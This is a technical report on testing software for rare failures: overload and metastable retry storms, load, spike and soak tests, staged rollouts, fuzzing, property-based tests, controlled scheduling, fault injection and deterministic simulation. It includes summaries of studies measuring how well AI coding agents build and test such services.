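S = Σ (Lⱼ / L) · (q′ⱼ / qⱼ)

Here Lⱼ/L is segment j's share of the program's lines, qⱼ is how often it ran per test, and q′ⱼ is how often it runs per demand in real use. Code that seldom ran in tests but often runs in real use makes S large.

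Bishop calculated S for a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When the test inputs were mostly mid-range values and the inputs in use were mostly extreme, S was 346. When the tests covered the whole range evenly, S was at most 1.2 for the changes Bishop tried. In theory, testers could make the bound independent of the profile by running each branch in proportion to the amount of code that depends on it. Bishop calls this a "fair" profile, but thinks loops and related decisions make it impractical for most real programs.

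Bishop therefore recommends keeping realistic tests and adding more for the least-used code. In the two-branch example where a change of profile made the bound 17 times weaker, 10,000 tests would run the less-used branch only 100 times. Adding 900 tests of that branch would reduce the factor from 17 to about 2.

The formula assumes that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its code runs. This is reasonable for a mistake in a rarely used branch, but not for a fault triggered by load. The Microsoft 365 fault was in constantly used code, so S could have been close to 1 even on the day of the outage, giving false reassurance.

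### When agents make the requests

A profile that was accurate at release can become outdated as AI agents start to use services for people. Little data seems to have been published on how agents change a service's traffic, but some changes are likely. A person looking for concert tickets might check a website a few times a day, while an agent could check every few seconds. Thousands of agents might also send requests within a second of tickets going on sale.

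Suppose this makes overload ten times as common, both on its own and during failover. The failure probability in the three-regime example rises from 2.2 to 21 per 100,000 demands, although nobody has changed the code. A team can calculate this without new tests by changing the weights, but only if it has measured each regime separately and not just the overall failure rate from proportional testing.

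The weights need regular updates, but quick updates can erase rare regimes. After each release, Bertolino and colleagues averaged the old profile equally with the latest usage data. This method adapts quickly to new kinds of traffic, but a regime's estimated share halves with every release in which it doesn't occur. For a team that releases ten times a day, one day without a failover would reduce the estimated share of failover about 1,000-fold. The team should estimate the shares of such regimes from years of incident records instead.

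Changing the weights is also not enough if agents behave differently from people within a regime. During an overload, many people give up, which reduces the load, but an agent may retry immediately and keep retrying for hours. The chance of failure under overload would then change too, so the team would have to measure it again with traffic that retries as agents do.

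## How are overload and long running tested, before and after release?

To measure how often a service fails under overload, a team has to overload it, so it needs to know where overload begins. The simplest model in queueing theory has one server that handles requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, the queue has no length limit, and handling times vary randomly around an average (with an exponential distribution). On average, each request then spends

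mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

For a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second:

| Load | Requests per second | Mean time in system | Chance that at least 50 requests are present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 500 | 2 ms | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 90% | 900 | 10 ms | 0.5% |
| 99% | 990 | 100 ms | 61% |

As load rises, delay climbs steeply because the service has less spare capacity to clear backlogs. If 50 extra requests arrive at once, clearing them takes about a tenth of a second at half load but about five seconds at 99%.

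A test at half load reveals little about how a system behaves in the last tenth of its capacity. Suppose a coding agent's change adds 10% to the work for each request, so capacity falls from 1,000 to about 909 requests a second. At 500 requests a second, the mean time rises from 2.0 to 2.4 milliseconds, which a tester could easily mistake for noise. At 900, it rises from 10 to 110 milliseconds. At 950, the old version would take 20 milliseconds, while the new version's backlog would keep growing.

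Some code also runs only when the system is handling many requests at once. If each request holds one of 50 database connections, a test at half load will almost never use them all, so it won't show what happens when none are left.

In a real service where many servers share one queue, delay stays low until closer to capacity than it would with a single server, then climbs more abruptly. Each task can also take longer as the queue grows, because tasks compete for locks and memory. Near capacity, delay takes a long time to level off, roughly 40 seconds at 99% load and over an hour at 99.9%, so a short test may end while delay is still rising.

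### Overload that outlasts its cause

In this model, the service recovers once load falls below capacity, but a real service may stay overloaded because the programs that call it react to delay. A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its cause has gone because the system's own reactions sustain it. Bronson and others described this kind of failure in 2021, using simplified examples from Facebook.

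Retries are a simple example of how overload can grow. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 900. A background job briefly takes half its capacity, and the queue grows until every request waits longer than its sender's time limit. Senders time out and retry, making up to three attempts per request, so 2,700 attempts now arrive every second.

When the background job ends, the service can handle 1,000 requests a second again, but 2,700 are still arriving. It spends its time on requests whose senders have already given up, so almost all requests fail and are retried. If users sent only 600 requests a second, retries would still bring the total to 1,800. The service is sure to recover only when users send fewer than about 333 requests a second, a third of its capacity.

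*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this rule, in which the safe load is normal capacity divided by the greatest possible amplification. Between that level and full capacity, a service works normally but is vulnerable. Operators usually accept this because staying below the safe load is expensive. Here, that would leave two-thirds of the capacity idle.

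Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 probable metastable failures, plus one at Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of them, and most outages of known length lasted several hours. They looked specifically for this type of failure, so their collection doesn't measure how common such failures are, but at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable.

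They also reproduced the retry problem on a small MongoDB database cluster handling about 6,200 requests a second. Each request had a three-second time limit and up to four retries. The cluster recovered after they cut the main server's processing power by 78% for ten seconds. After an 80% cut of the same length, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, successful requests fell by 90%, and the cluster didn't recover when full processing power returned. It did recover when the 80% cut lasted nine seconds, or when the load was about 30% lower.

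A service could pass a recovery test and still fail after a slightly longer disruption. Repeating the test with disruptions of many sizes and durations on production-scale hardware would be expensive. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using queueing models and simulations to predict which conditions are dangerous. A team could then run the expensive tests only under those conditions.

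### Five tests, in order

The order matters because the first test measures the capacity that the others depend on.

| Test | Measurement | When to stop | Faults in generated code it could expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Step load: raise the load by 10% of the expected peak every 15 minutes | Correct answers per second, and the delay of the slowest 1% of requests | More load no longer produces more correct answers | A queue with no limit, or a lock that one task holds during slow work |
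| 2. Spike: triple the load for 30 seconds | Time until delay returns to normal | Delay is normal, or recovery has taken twice the calculated time | Retries that all clients send at the same moment |
| 3. Loss of capacity: remove servers or slow down a dependency at peak load | Load, delay and busy workers on the remaining servers | A further server fails, or the service has been steady for 15 minutes | Missing time limits on calls to other systems |
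| 4. Recovery: undo test 3 but keep the load at its peak | Attempts received and requests completed | The service recovers, if necessary after the tester lowers the load in steps | Retries without a limit or without backoff (waits that get longer each time) |
| 5. Soak: run at normal load for several days, with some errors | Memory, open connections, disk space and counters | The trend is clear enough to project to the next restart | Leaks and counters that overflow |

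In the step test, the load generator should send requests on a fixed schedule, whether or not earlier ones have finished. Many tools instead simulate a fixed number of users who each wait for a response before sending another request. With 100 simulated users, such a tool can send only 100 requests a second if each response takes one second, and fewer if responses take longer, so the load falls as the service slows down.

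The tester should count correct answers that arrive in time, because a service with an unlimited queue may return no errors while every answer arrives too late. *AIRA* (2026) argues that AI-written code tends to hide errors and keep running in a degraded state. If so, an error count would be even more misleading, and the tester should check the results themselves, for example by comparing the orders sent with the orders in the database.

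For the spike test, testers can calculate the expected recovery time from the load and the service's capacity. If load rises from 600 to 1,800 requests a second for 30 seconds, a service that can handle 1,000 a second builds up a backlog of 24,000. Once load returns to 600, the service can clear 400 a second, so it should recover in a minute. If recovery takes much longer, something is adding work, probably retries.

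If ten servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second, share a peak of 800 requests a second, the mean time by the formula is 50 milliseconds. Losing one server raises it to 90 milliseconds, and losing two leaves no spare capacity. This test comes closest to the conditions that Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes for the November outage.

A slow dependency can do more damage than a dead one, because calls to a dead one often fail at once. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) notes that the causes repeatedly found in studies of cloud failures include retries that add load and missing time limits. It also reports that Spring AI 2.0, a framework for calling language models from Java programs, defaults to three retries and a 60-second limit on the whole call. If the model provider hangs, each worker in a 50-worker service can be stuck for a minute,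 so the service handles less than one request a second. A reviewer who only checked that a time limit existed would approve this code.

The simulated clients in the recovery test must retry as real clients do, or the service will recover more easily than it would in production. If the service doesn't recover at peak load, the tester lowers the load until it does and records that level. Operators will need this figure in a real outage to decide how much traffic to turn away.

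In a soak test, measuring how fast memory use grows is quicker than waiting for the service to fail. If memory use grows by 20 MB a day and 2 GB is free, the service will run out in about 100 days, and the team can compare this with the longest time between restarts. The test also needs to include errors, because some leaks happen only when something fails. The connection pool from the start of the report loses a connection only when a query fails, so with 100 queries a second and 1% of them failing, it would be empty in under a minute. If a counter takes weeks to overflow, the tester should start it just below its limit.

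### Load tests of AI-written services

*ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) load-tested one specialised kind of AI-written service, a system that runs a language model and answers requests to it. Eleven models, working as coding agents, each wrote a system for three combinations of language model and hardware, with eight hours for each system. The researchers then replayed recorded coding sessions against each system for 30 minutes. They divided the total value of the requests that met targets for delay by the cost of the hardware.

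Of the 33 attempts, 22 produced a system that passed all the checks, and 13 of those beat the better of two widely used systems, vLLM and SGLang. The largest improvement over them came from Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose system delivered 4.87 times as much value per dollar as vLLM. So agents can write software that performs very well under load, though the comparison favours them somewhat because they could specialise in one workload, while vLLM and SGLang have to work for all users.

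Several failures involved conditions that the agents' own tests had missed. Qwen3.8-Max changed the rule for admitting requests and tested its new rule with a short prompt and a replay that completed 11 requests. In the final test, the system stalled because prompts in a certain range of lengths could never start, even after all other requests had finished. Kimi K3's system crashed when it stored the same text in its cache a second time. In eight of the 11 failed attempts, a related symptom had appeared before the agent submitted its work.

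In another case, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the number of simultaneous sessions from 10 to 16 after a 15-minute test gave a better score. In the final test, the share of value that met the delay targets fell from 76% to 17%. The 15-minute test had started with an unusually light mix of sessions, near the lightest 4% of possible samples. Zhong and colleagues found this by checking 128 other samples, which took less than eight seconds.

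Short tests generally gave scores that were too high. Average scores from five-minute measurements were 1.42 to 1.70 times as high as those from 30-minute ones, while scores from 15-minute measurements were at most 1.21 times as high. Even the full test may put too little load on a system, because it waits for each answer before sending the requests that depend on it, so a slow system receives fewer requests in the same time.

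These agents also had load-testing tools and a score that rewarded using them, which a typical request to build a website doesn't include. *BackendForge* (2026) is closer to that kind of work, with 56 tasks in which agents write a complete web service. Its tests send an average of about 440 requests to each service and check the responses against a written specification. A busy service might get that many requests in a second, so passing these tests is little evidence of how a service handles overload or whether it has leaks.

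An agent can also misjudge load when it only reads the code. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added performance problems to seven human-written systems, each made up of several services, and asked agents to make them faster. The best of nine combinations of model and agent software recovered only 42% of the lost performance on average. In one case, the agent noticed a lock around five cache reads but left it alone because the reads were fast. Under simultaneous traffic, requests queued for the lock and delay rose 141-fold.

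The agents could run a load test but were not explicitly told to measure anything. In a single further trial, giving one combination a tool that measured where time was spent raised its average from 39% to 48%. The models were GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and stronger models may do better. Still, a team can easily give any agent load measurements.

### Replaying real traffic

Before release, a team can record production requests and send copies to the new version, discarding its answers. The team then doesn't have to guess how people use the service. It can also double the load by replaying an hour of traffic in 30 minutes.

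The copies must not charge customers or send emails, so the team has to replace some dependencies with imitations. An imitation payment provider that always answers in ten milliseconds removes one of the main causes of overload, which is a slow dependency. A recording also captures only the conditions at the time, and its requests don't react to the new version. If the new version is slow, real users would reload the page and real programs would retry, but the recording doesn't include those extra requests. As Claude Opus 5.5's light sample shows, the team should also check how typical the recording is and replay some of the busiest periods on record.

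### What a 1% rollout can detect

In a staged rollout, a new version first gets a small share of real traffic. If a service receives 900 requests a second, a 1% share is 32,400 requests an hour. A fault that makes one request in 1,000 fail would cause about 32 failures in that hour and affect few users. If none of the requests fails, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate is about 93 per million requests.

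Smaller differences take longer to detect. If the old version fails on one demand in 1,000, an hour is enough to notice that the new one fails twice as often. Detecting a 10% increase would take about a day. If only one customer's data trigger a fault, a rollout to a random 1% of customers has a 99% chance of leaving that customer out.

The biggest gap is in faults that depend on total load. Suppose the old version sends a shared database 920 queries a second, the database can handle 1,000, and the new version sends 10% more queries for the same work:

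| Share of traffic on the new version | Database load | Mean time per query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 92.0% | 12.5 ms |
| 1% | 92.1% | 12.6 ms |
| 10% | 92.9% | 14.1 ms |
| 50% | 96.6% | 29 ms |
| 80% | 99.4% | 156 ms |
| 100% | 101.2% | Grows without limit |

At the 1% stage, the change is too small to notice. Comparing the two versions wouldn't help much at any stage, because both wait for the same database and slow down together. The team should instead measure how much work each request causes in every shared system. Even at the 1% stage, they would see 10% more queries per request and could calculate that the database would not handle a full rollout.

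Each stage should also last long enough to include a daily peak, although that still won't reveal a fault that needs several unusual conditions at once. If such a fault surfaces months later, as Microsoft's July defect did, undoing the change is hard. A team that releases ten times a day would have made about 900 releases in three months. Returning to the version from before the fault would remove every security fix made since, and the old version might not read data that newer ones have written.

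A feature flag can switch off one piece of code without rolling back the rest of the release, if the team has kept the flag and the old code still works. But undoing the change may not end a metastable failure, because continuing retries keep the service overloaded. Restarting servers to install the old version also reduces capacity when the service has none to spare.

### Load tests in production

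Only the production system has the real data, hardware and dependencies, so some companies also run load tests there. Huang and colleagues describe one such test at Twitter on a busy day. The service had run for several years with regular stress tests. As the load peaked, the share of successful requests began to fall. Operators reduced the load in stages, but the success rate kept falling even after the load was below its pre-peak level. It recovered only when they restarted the service.

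The cause was garbage collection, which automatically frees memory that a program no longer needs. Longer queues kept more data in memory, so garbage collection took more processing time, which slowed requests and made the queues even longer. Huang and colleagues reproduced the loop in a small Java program and found that more memory made the service less vulnerable.

The Twitter test found a weakness, but the failure continued after the test ended. One precaution is to add artificial load at a quiet time, when user traffic is below the level at which the service recovered in the recovery test. Another is to send more real traffic to a few servers. This limits the harm but, like a 1% rollout, doesn't increase the load on a shared database.

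### Protections against overload

Limits on retries make the most difference in the example with 900 requests a second:

| Retry policy | Most attempts per user request | Load from which the service is sure to recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry until it works | No limit | None |
| Two retries | 3 | Below 333 per second |
| One retry | 2 | Below 500 per second |
| Retry budget of 10% | 1.1 on average | Below 909 per second |

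A retry budget limits retries to a share of all requests, here one retry for every ten. With this budget, the service would recover on its own at 900 requests a second.

Limits on attempts per request multiply when services call each other. If three layers each make up to three attempts, one user request can become 27 attempts at the last service. That service is then sure to recover only below 37 user requests a second. Generated code could easily have this problem, because an agent may add a sensible retry loop around a library that already retries, and each layer would still pass its own tests. A tester can find the problem by making the last service fail and counting how many attempts reach it per user request.

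*Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of recovery methods, recommends limiting retries and using backoff with randomly varied waits. Backoff gives a service time to recover from a short disruption, but in a long overload it only postpones the retries. If 900 new requests arrive each second and each eventually makes three attempts, the service will still receive 2,700 attempts a second once the delayed retries start arriving.

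The review also suggests setting time limits slightly above the delay that 95% of requests stay within. This could be risky near capacity. In the simple queue, 95% of requests finish within 30 milliseconds at 900 requests a second, but if the load rises to 950, about 22% take longer. Retrying those would push the load above capacity, so the time limit could start a metastable failure. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with a cache in front of a database, the system withstood larger disruptions with a two-second limit than with a one-second limit. But a longer limit keeps workers busy longer when a dependency hangs, so the team should test the limit with both a rise in load and a hung dependency.

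Load shedding means rejecting some requests immediately so that the service can answer the rest in time. In the retry example, 1,000 of the 2,700 attempts would then succeed each second, and fewer requests would need a retry. If rejections used almost no capacity, attempts would fall to about 1,820 a second after one round of retries, then to 1,490, and below 1,000 after six rounds. The service would recover even if users kept sending requests at the same rate. To test this, the team raises the load to two or three times capacity and checks that the number of correct answers stays close to its maximum.

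A circuit breaker stops calls to a dependency after repeated errors, then lets a few through to check whether the dependency has recovered. To test the breaker, engineers make the dependency fail for a few minutes, count the calls that still reach it, and then restore it. One possible fault is that the breaker never lets traffic through again. Another fault appears only when many copies of the service are running, because they may all resume calls at the same moment and overload the dependency again.

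All these protections are code that seldom runs, so they may contain latent faults of their own. The team should also repeat each test with the protection switched off, because if the service still recovers, the overload was too mild to test the protection. Zhong and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a system written by Claude Opus 5.5. The agent had added code to pause requests when memory ran short, and then shrank the cache to force this code to run. The test exposed an older fault that produced invalid output, which the agent repaired. The system passed all three of the researchers' stress tests with the repair and failed all three without it.

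## How can rare timings, faults and inputs be produced on purpose?

Shrinking the cache triggered code that would otherwise have run only during a real memory shortage. Testers can force unusual inputs, rare timings and failures of other systems in much the same way, and some tools do this automatically.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer starts with a program and a few valid inputs. It changes an input at random, runs the program and watches for a crash or a hang. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which branches of the code ran. If a changed input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps that input and changes it further.

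Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes. A random file passes this check about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program checks one byte at a time, a fuzzer that can detect each successful check can find the bytes one by one. Each byte has 256 possible values, so this takes about 1,000 tries on average, or several times more if the fuzzer also has to find which byte to change.

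A plain fuzzer finds inputs that crash or hang the program, but it doesn't detect wrong answers. It also works poorly on highly structured inputs such as source code, because most random changes make them invalid, so only the code that rejects bad input runs. The compiler-testing tools Csmith and YARPGen avoid this problem by generating valid programs from scratch.

Coding agents often skip this step. In September 2026, *agentic testing* reported an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for Zstd, a data-compression format, 160 times under each of 30 sets of instructions. Agents told to use fuzzing mostly sent random bytes or slightly altered valid files, which the program rejected. They generated structured random inputs in only 10 of the 160 runs, but half of those found real bugs. Agents with no testing instructions did better than average, so naming a technique was not enough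 to make agents use it well.

### Property-based testing

A property is a statement that should hold for every valid input, for example that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The tester writes the property and a generator that produces random valid inputs. A library then checks the property on many of these inputs (100 by default in Hypothesis, a widely used Python library).

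One real fault was in a function from a toolkit for Amazon's cloud. The function splits a dictionary, a table of keys and values, into chunks of a given size. Putting the chunks back together should give the original dictionary, and a test of this property could look like this:

```python
@given(st.dictionaries(st.text(), st.integers()), st.integers(1, 10))
def test_chunks_rejoin(data, size):
    joined = {}
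    for chunk in slice_dictionary(data, size):
        joined.update(chunk)
    assert joined == data
```

The first line is the generator. It produces a dictionary with text keys and whole-number values, and a chunk size from 1 to 10.

The function never moved past the first chunk, so it returned that chunk repeatedly. A dictionary that fits into one chunk still comes back correctly, so a hand-written test with three entries and a chunk size of ten would pass. Hypothesis might first find a failure with seven entries, long keys and a chunk size of three. It then shrinks the failing case by removing entries, shortening keys and lowering numbers, keeping each change if the test still fails. It should end with something like `{"": 0, "0": 0}` and a chunk size of one. The test passes with a single entry, so the smallest failing case shows that the bug appears only when there is a second chunk.

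A test can miss faults because the property it checks is too weak. A sorting function that loses half its numbers still passes a test that only checks whether the output is in order. The input generator matters just as much. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in the PostgreSQL database that appeared when two rows tied in the sort order. The generator chose sort keys from only five numbers and an empty value, so ties were common. With random 64-bit keys, the test could have run for years without producing a tie.

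### Properties written by language models

Few programmers write property-based tests, partly because it's hard to think of good properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent write these tests for 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, read the code and documentation, wrote properties, ran the tests and decided which failures to report. It wrote 984 reports, including the one about the dictionary function.

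Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten larger systems, including databases and compilers.

| Study | What people checked | Number | Real faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maaz and colleagues | A random sample of higher-ranked reports | 50 | 28 (56%) |
| Maaz and colleagues | The reports with the top score | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Naziri and colleagues | A random sample of test failures | 30 | 9 (30%) |
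| Naziri and colleagues | Reports sent to the software's maintainers | 180 | 109 confirmed (61%), 3 rejected, 68 unanswered |

The 56% is probably too high for all 984 reports, because the sample left out the fifth that a model had ranked lowest. It also depends on the judgement of two reviewers, who often disagreed at first and thought only 16 of the 50 reports were worth sending to the maintainers. One report outside this count shows why reports are hard to judge. The agent found that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports an older calendar.

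In Naziri's study, maintainers confirmed 109 of the 112 reports they answered, although only about 30% of the sampled failures were real. Filtering probably explains most of this difference. A second agent discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced every fault before reporting it. The second agent may also have discarded some real faults, because nobody reviewed what it rejected. Of the 109 confirmed faults, 65 were new. Other people had independently reported the remaining 44, but only after the model's training data ended.

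Only 24 of the 180 reports were about crashes, unhandled errors or hangs. The rest were about wrong results, which an ordinary fuzzer would miss. For example, cronie, which starts jobs at set times, listed an extra run at midnight on Monday for a job that should have run only on Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. The fuzzers were better at finding crashes. MetaMut, a compiler fuzzer, found 23 crashes in two compilers after 12 hours on each, while the agent's tests found four different ones.

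These results look much better than those in *agentic testing*, where 63 of 160 runs with a property-based testing library checked only one property. One likely reason is that Maaz's agent had a long list of steps, including studying what inputs the code expects and questioning every failure, while the Zstd agents had only the name of a technique. The Zstd agents were also testing code they had just written, so they may have repeated their own mistakes. Some tests of bit order used data that was the same backwards, so a program that read the bits in the wrong order passed.

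### Controlled scheduling

Random inputs don't help much when a fault depends on timing. In an ordinary test, the operating system controls which thread runs next, and the order tends to be similar every time. A controlled scheduler sets the order instead and lets only one thread run at a time.

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) describes a scheduler with a known minimum chance of triggering a timing fault. The paper measures how hard a fault is to trigger by its depth, the smallest number of ordering constraints that is enough to trigger it. Each constraint requires one step to happen before another. If a thread crashes because it uses an object before another thread has created it, the depth is 1. The double-booked last seat has depth 2, because each customer's check must happen before the other customer's booking.

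To look for faults of depth d, the scheduler does the following:

1. It gives each thread a random priority.
2. It always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something.
3. At d − 1 randomly chosen steps, it moves the running thread below all the threads that still have their original priority.

With n threads and k steps in total, the chance that one run triggers the fault is at least

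1 / (n · k^(d−1))

A fault of depth 1 occurs if one particular thread has the lowest priority, which has a 1/n chance with n threads. Each further constraint needs a priority change at the right step, which has a 1/k chance with k steps.

Suppose two threads take 1,000 steps in total while booking the last seat. The chance of a double booking is at least 1/(2 × 1,000), or 1 in 2,000, per run. As in the zero-failure bound, a 95% chance of seeing at least one double booking takes about 3 × 2,000 = 6,000 runs.

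| Depth | Guaranteed chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,000 | About 6,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 2 million | About 6 million |

The real chance is often higher. In the seat example, the scheduler has to interrupt whichever thread goes first, after it checks the seat and before it books it. The chance of this is 1 in 1,000 if it can happen at only one step, and 1 in 100 if ten steps separate the check from the booking.

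Choosing a thread at random before every step would work much worse than giving the threads random priorities. Suppose a fault occurs only if one particular thread completes 20 steps before the other begins. A coin toss at each step would produce that order about once in a million runs, while random priorities would produce it in half of them.

Burckhardt and colleagues compared their scheduler with two common methods on programs with known faults. Stress testing ran each program a million times under heavy load, and the other method added random delays.

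| Program | Stress test | Random delays | Priority scheduler | Guaranteed minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier transform | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Simulation of moving bodies | 0.7% | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| File compression (pbzip2) | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.01% |
| Work queue | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Data channels (Dryad) | 0 | 0 | 16% | 0.002% |

Three of these faults never appeared in a million runs of the stress test. The 49% is slightly below the guarantee because the tool doesn't follow the algorithm exactly. If a high-priority thread keeps checking whether a low-priority one has finished, strict priorities would leave both stuck, so the tool sometimes lowers the first thread's priority.

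The scheduler made programs run two to three times slower, which is acceptable given the faults it finds. The more serious limit is that its guarantee weakens quickly in large programs. A test of the Firefox browser had 12 threads and about three million steps at which threads could affect each other, so the guaranteed chance of finding a fault of depth 2 was 1 in 36 million. The scheduler did find a new fault in Firefox, but it was set to look for faults of depth 1.

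The guarantee also assumes that memory operations take effect in the order the program lists them. Gao (2022) points out in *Probabilistic Testing for Weak Memory Concurrency* that the guarantee doesn't apply when compilers relax that order, as modern ones do to make programs faster. The scheduler also can only rearrange tests that somebody has written, so it won't produce a double booking unless a test has two customers try to book the same seat.

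### Getting agents to write concurrent tests

In *ConCovUp*, Cai, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing tests. Their system lists pairs of places in the code where two threads could access the same data and at least one would change it. A test covers a pair if two threads reach those places and access the same memory address during a run.

The system uses three agents. The first uses program analysis to find the pairs. The second traces backwards from each place in a pair to work out which inputs would reach it. In a hash table, for instance, inserting a new key might make the table grow, while inserting an existing key only reads its size. The third agent writes a test that runs both operations at once. If the test misses the pair, the system tries again, up to a fixed limit.

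On nine C and C++ libraries, the tests covered an average of 68.1% of the pairs, compared with 36.6% for tests written by Claude Code without the extra tools. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Giving Claude Code only a list of the pairs raised its coverage to just 39.2%, so its main difficulty was reaching the right code with shared data rather than knowing where to look. In the compression library zlib, many of its tests gave each thread a separate data stream, so the threads ran concurrently without sharing data.

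Each library took between 20 and 79 minutes. The average was 55.9% with GPT-5.4 and 28.1% with Kimi K2.5.

A test can cover a pair of accesses without running them in the harmful order or finding a fault. A team could run these tests under a controlled scheduler to try more orders, though Cai and colleagues didn't do this. A separate data race detector gave 19 warnings when it ran the tests, but they don't report how many were real.

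### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing errors on purpose to see how software reacts. The simplest way is to replace a call to another system with a version that fails on command.

| Fault | How to cause it | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost message | Drop a request, or let it through and drop the reply | The program tries again without doing the work twice |
| Full disk | Use a very small disk, or make writes return a "no space" error | No half-written file remains, and no confirmed data is lost |
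| Slow dependency | Hold each reply for 30 seconds | Other requests still get answers |
| Clock jump | Give the program a clock that the tester can move | Nothing expires early, repeats or waits for an hour |

Dropping the reply to a payment request can reveal retry code that charges the customer twice, because the first payment has already gone through. A test that drops only requests would miss this bug, because the customer hasn't paid yet and a retry is harmless.

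Injecting two faults together matters because the first starts the recovery code, and only a second can test how that code handles errors. Suppose a booking service gives each payment a number, so that the payment provider can recognise a retry, and saves the number to disk. If the disk is full, the service carries on without saving the number, and the payment still works. If a reply gets lost, the service safely retries with the saved number. But if both happen, the service finds no number, creates a new one and charges the customer twice. Tests of each fault alone would miss this bug. Most of the distributed-system failures in the incident studies needed more than one event.

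Random injection can find such pairs, but the fault rate has to be chosen carefully. Suppose a test makes 200 calls that could fail, and each fails independently with a chance of 1%. A particular pair fails together in about one run in 10,000, so a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 30,000 runs. At a rate of 10%, it takes only about 300 runs, but each run has 20 faults on average, and the program may give up before it reaches the interesting code.

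Testing all 19,900 pairs of the original 200 calls can miss failures, because the first fault changes what the program does next and the second may need to hit a retry that wasn't among those calls.

### Deterministic simulation

Faults and timing are hardest to test in systems that run on many machines. A stress test may cause a failure, but *Model-based Testing of Practical Distributed Systems in Actor Model* (2025) notes that it's difficult to recreate the scenario afterwards. Deterministic simulation solves this by running the whole system, with all its machines, inside one program.

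The simulator replaces the clock, the network and the disks with imitations. It handles one event at a time, such as a message arriving or a timer going off. A random number generator determines which event comes next, how long each message takes and which faults occur. Its sequence of numbers depends on a starting number called the seed, so running the same code with the same seed repeats every event exactly. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, an engineer can reuse the seed from that run to reproduce it every time, with more logging added.

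Simulated time can also skip ahead. If every machine is waiting for a timer that goes off in an hour, the simulator moves the clock forward an hour. According to *Formal Model Guided Conformance Testing for Blockchains* (2025), tests that would take hours or days of system time can run in seconds or minutes.

The method became known through FoundationDB, a distributed database that dates from 2009. *FoundationDB* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the database's developers test every new feature in simulation under many possible faults. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes Amazon's use of the same approach for a newer database. Amazon's engineers simulate lost, slow and reordered messages before release, then inject faults into the deployed system under load to check that the simulation was right.

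### Simulation with coding agents

Simulation suits coding agents because they can run it without help and get an exact failing case to work on. *Finding Bugs in a Coding Agent with Lightweight DST* (Wickström, 2025) applies a simple version to the software of Amp, a coding agent. Users had reported corrupted conversations and an agent that seemed to run forever, and these problems were nearly impossible to reproduce by hand.

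The most detailed account comes from the monitoring company Datadog, where agents wrote a streaming service called Helix. Keles, Menon and colleagues report in *Closing the verification loop* that the first version compiled and passed its unit tests. They then ran it in a simulator with network, disk and machine faults, at about five seconds per run. The simulator also lengthened the periods in which two operations could interfere, which makes interference more likely, as do the extra steps between checking and booking a seat.

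The simulation found a bug that lost data. Helix removed messages from memory before it had finished saving them to disk. Normally the save succeeded, but when the simulator made the disk fail before the save finished, Helix no longer had the messages and could not retry. The unit tests had missed this bug, and Keles and colleagues think a reviewer could easily have missed it too.

The engineers first required each component to run 500 seeds without a failure. By the zero-failure bound, a fault could still cause a failure in up to 0.6% of such runs. They later ran ten million seeds across all components. At five seconds per seed, this takes about 580 days on one processor, or 14 hours on 1,000. These runs are strong evidence of how the software behaves under the simulated conditions, but they don't give a failure rate in use, because the engineers chose how often the simulated disks fail.

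### What simulation costs and misses

The main drawback is the preparation required. Engineers working on Aurora DSQL had to make the code deterministic, including the order in which threads run, and then build the simulator. Keles and colleagues estimate that stating precisely what the system must guarantee takes two to three times as much mental effort as writing the code. An agent can write much of the code and the simulator, but if it misunderstands how disks fail, it may make the same mistake in both.

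For existing software, controlling the whole machine takes less work than changing the program. Antithesis, a company that sells this service, runs a customer's whole system on one processor core inside a virtual machine that behaves identically every time. In April 2026, the company announced tools that let coding agents use the service without human help (Antithesis, 2026). This removes much of the preparation, but somebody still has to define what counts as a failure.

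Exact replay can break without anyone noticing. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes a check for this, in which developers record one last random number at the end of each run. If two runs with the same seed end with different numbers, something outside the simulator's control has affected them. The developers found one case in which runs no longer repeated exactly.

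A seed is also tied to one version of the code. After a repair, the program may use the random numbers in a different order, and the same seed would then produce different events. A pass with the old seed is therefore weak evidence that the repair works, and the team should turn the failing case into a separate test.

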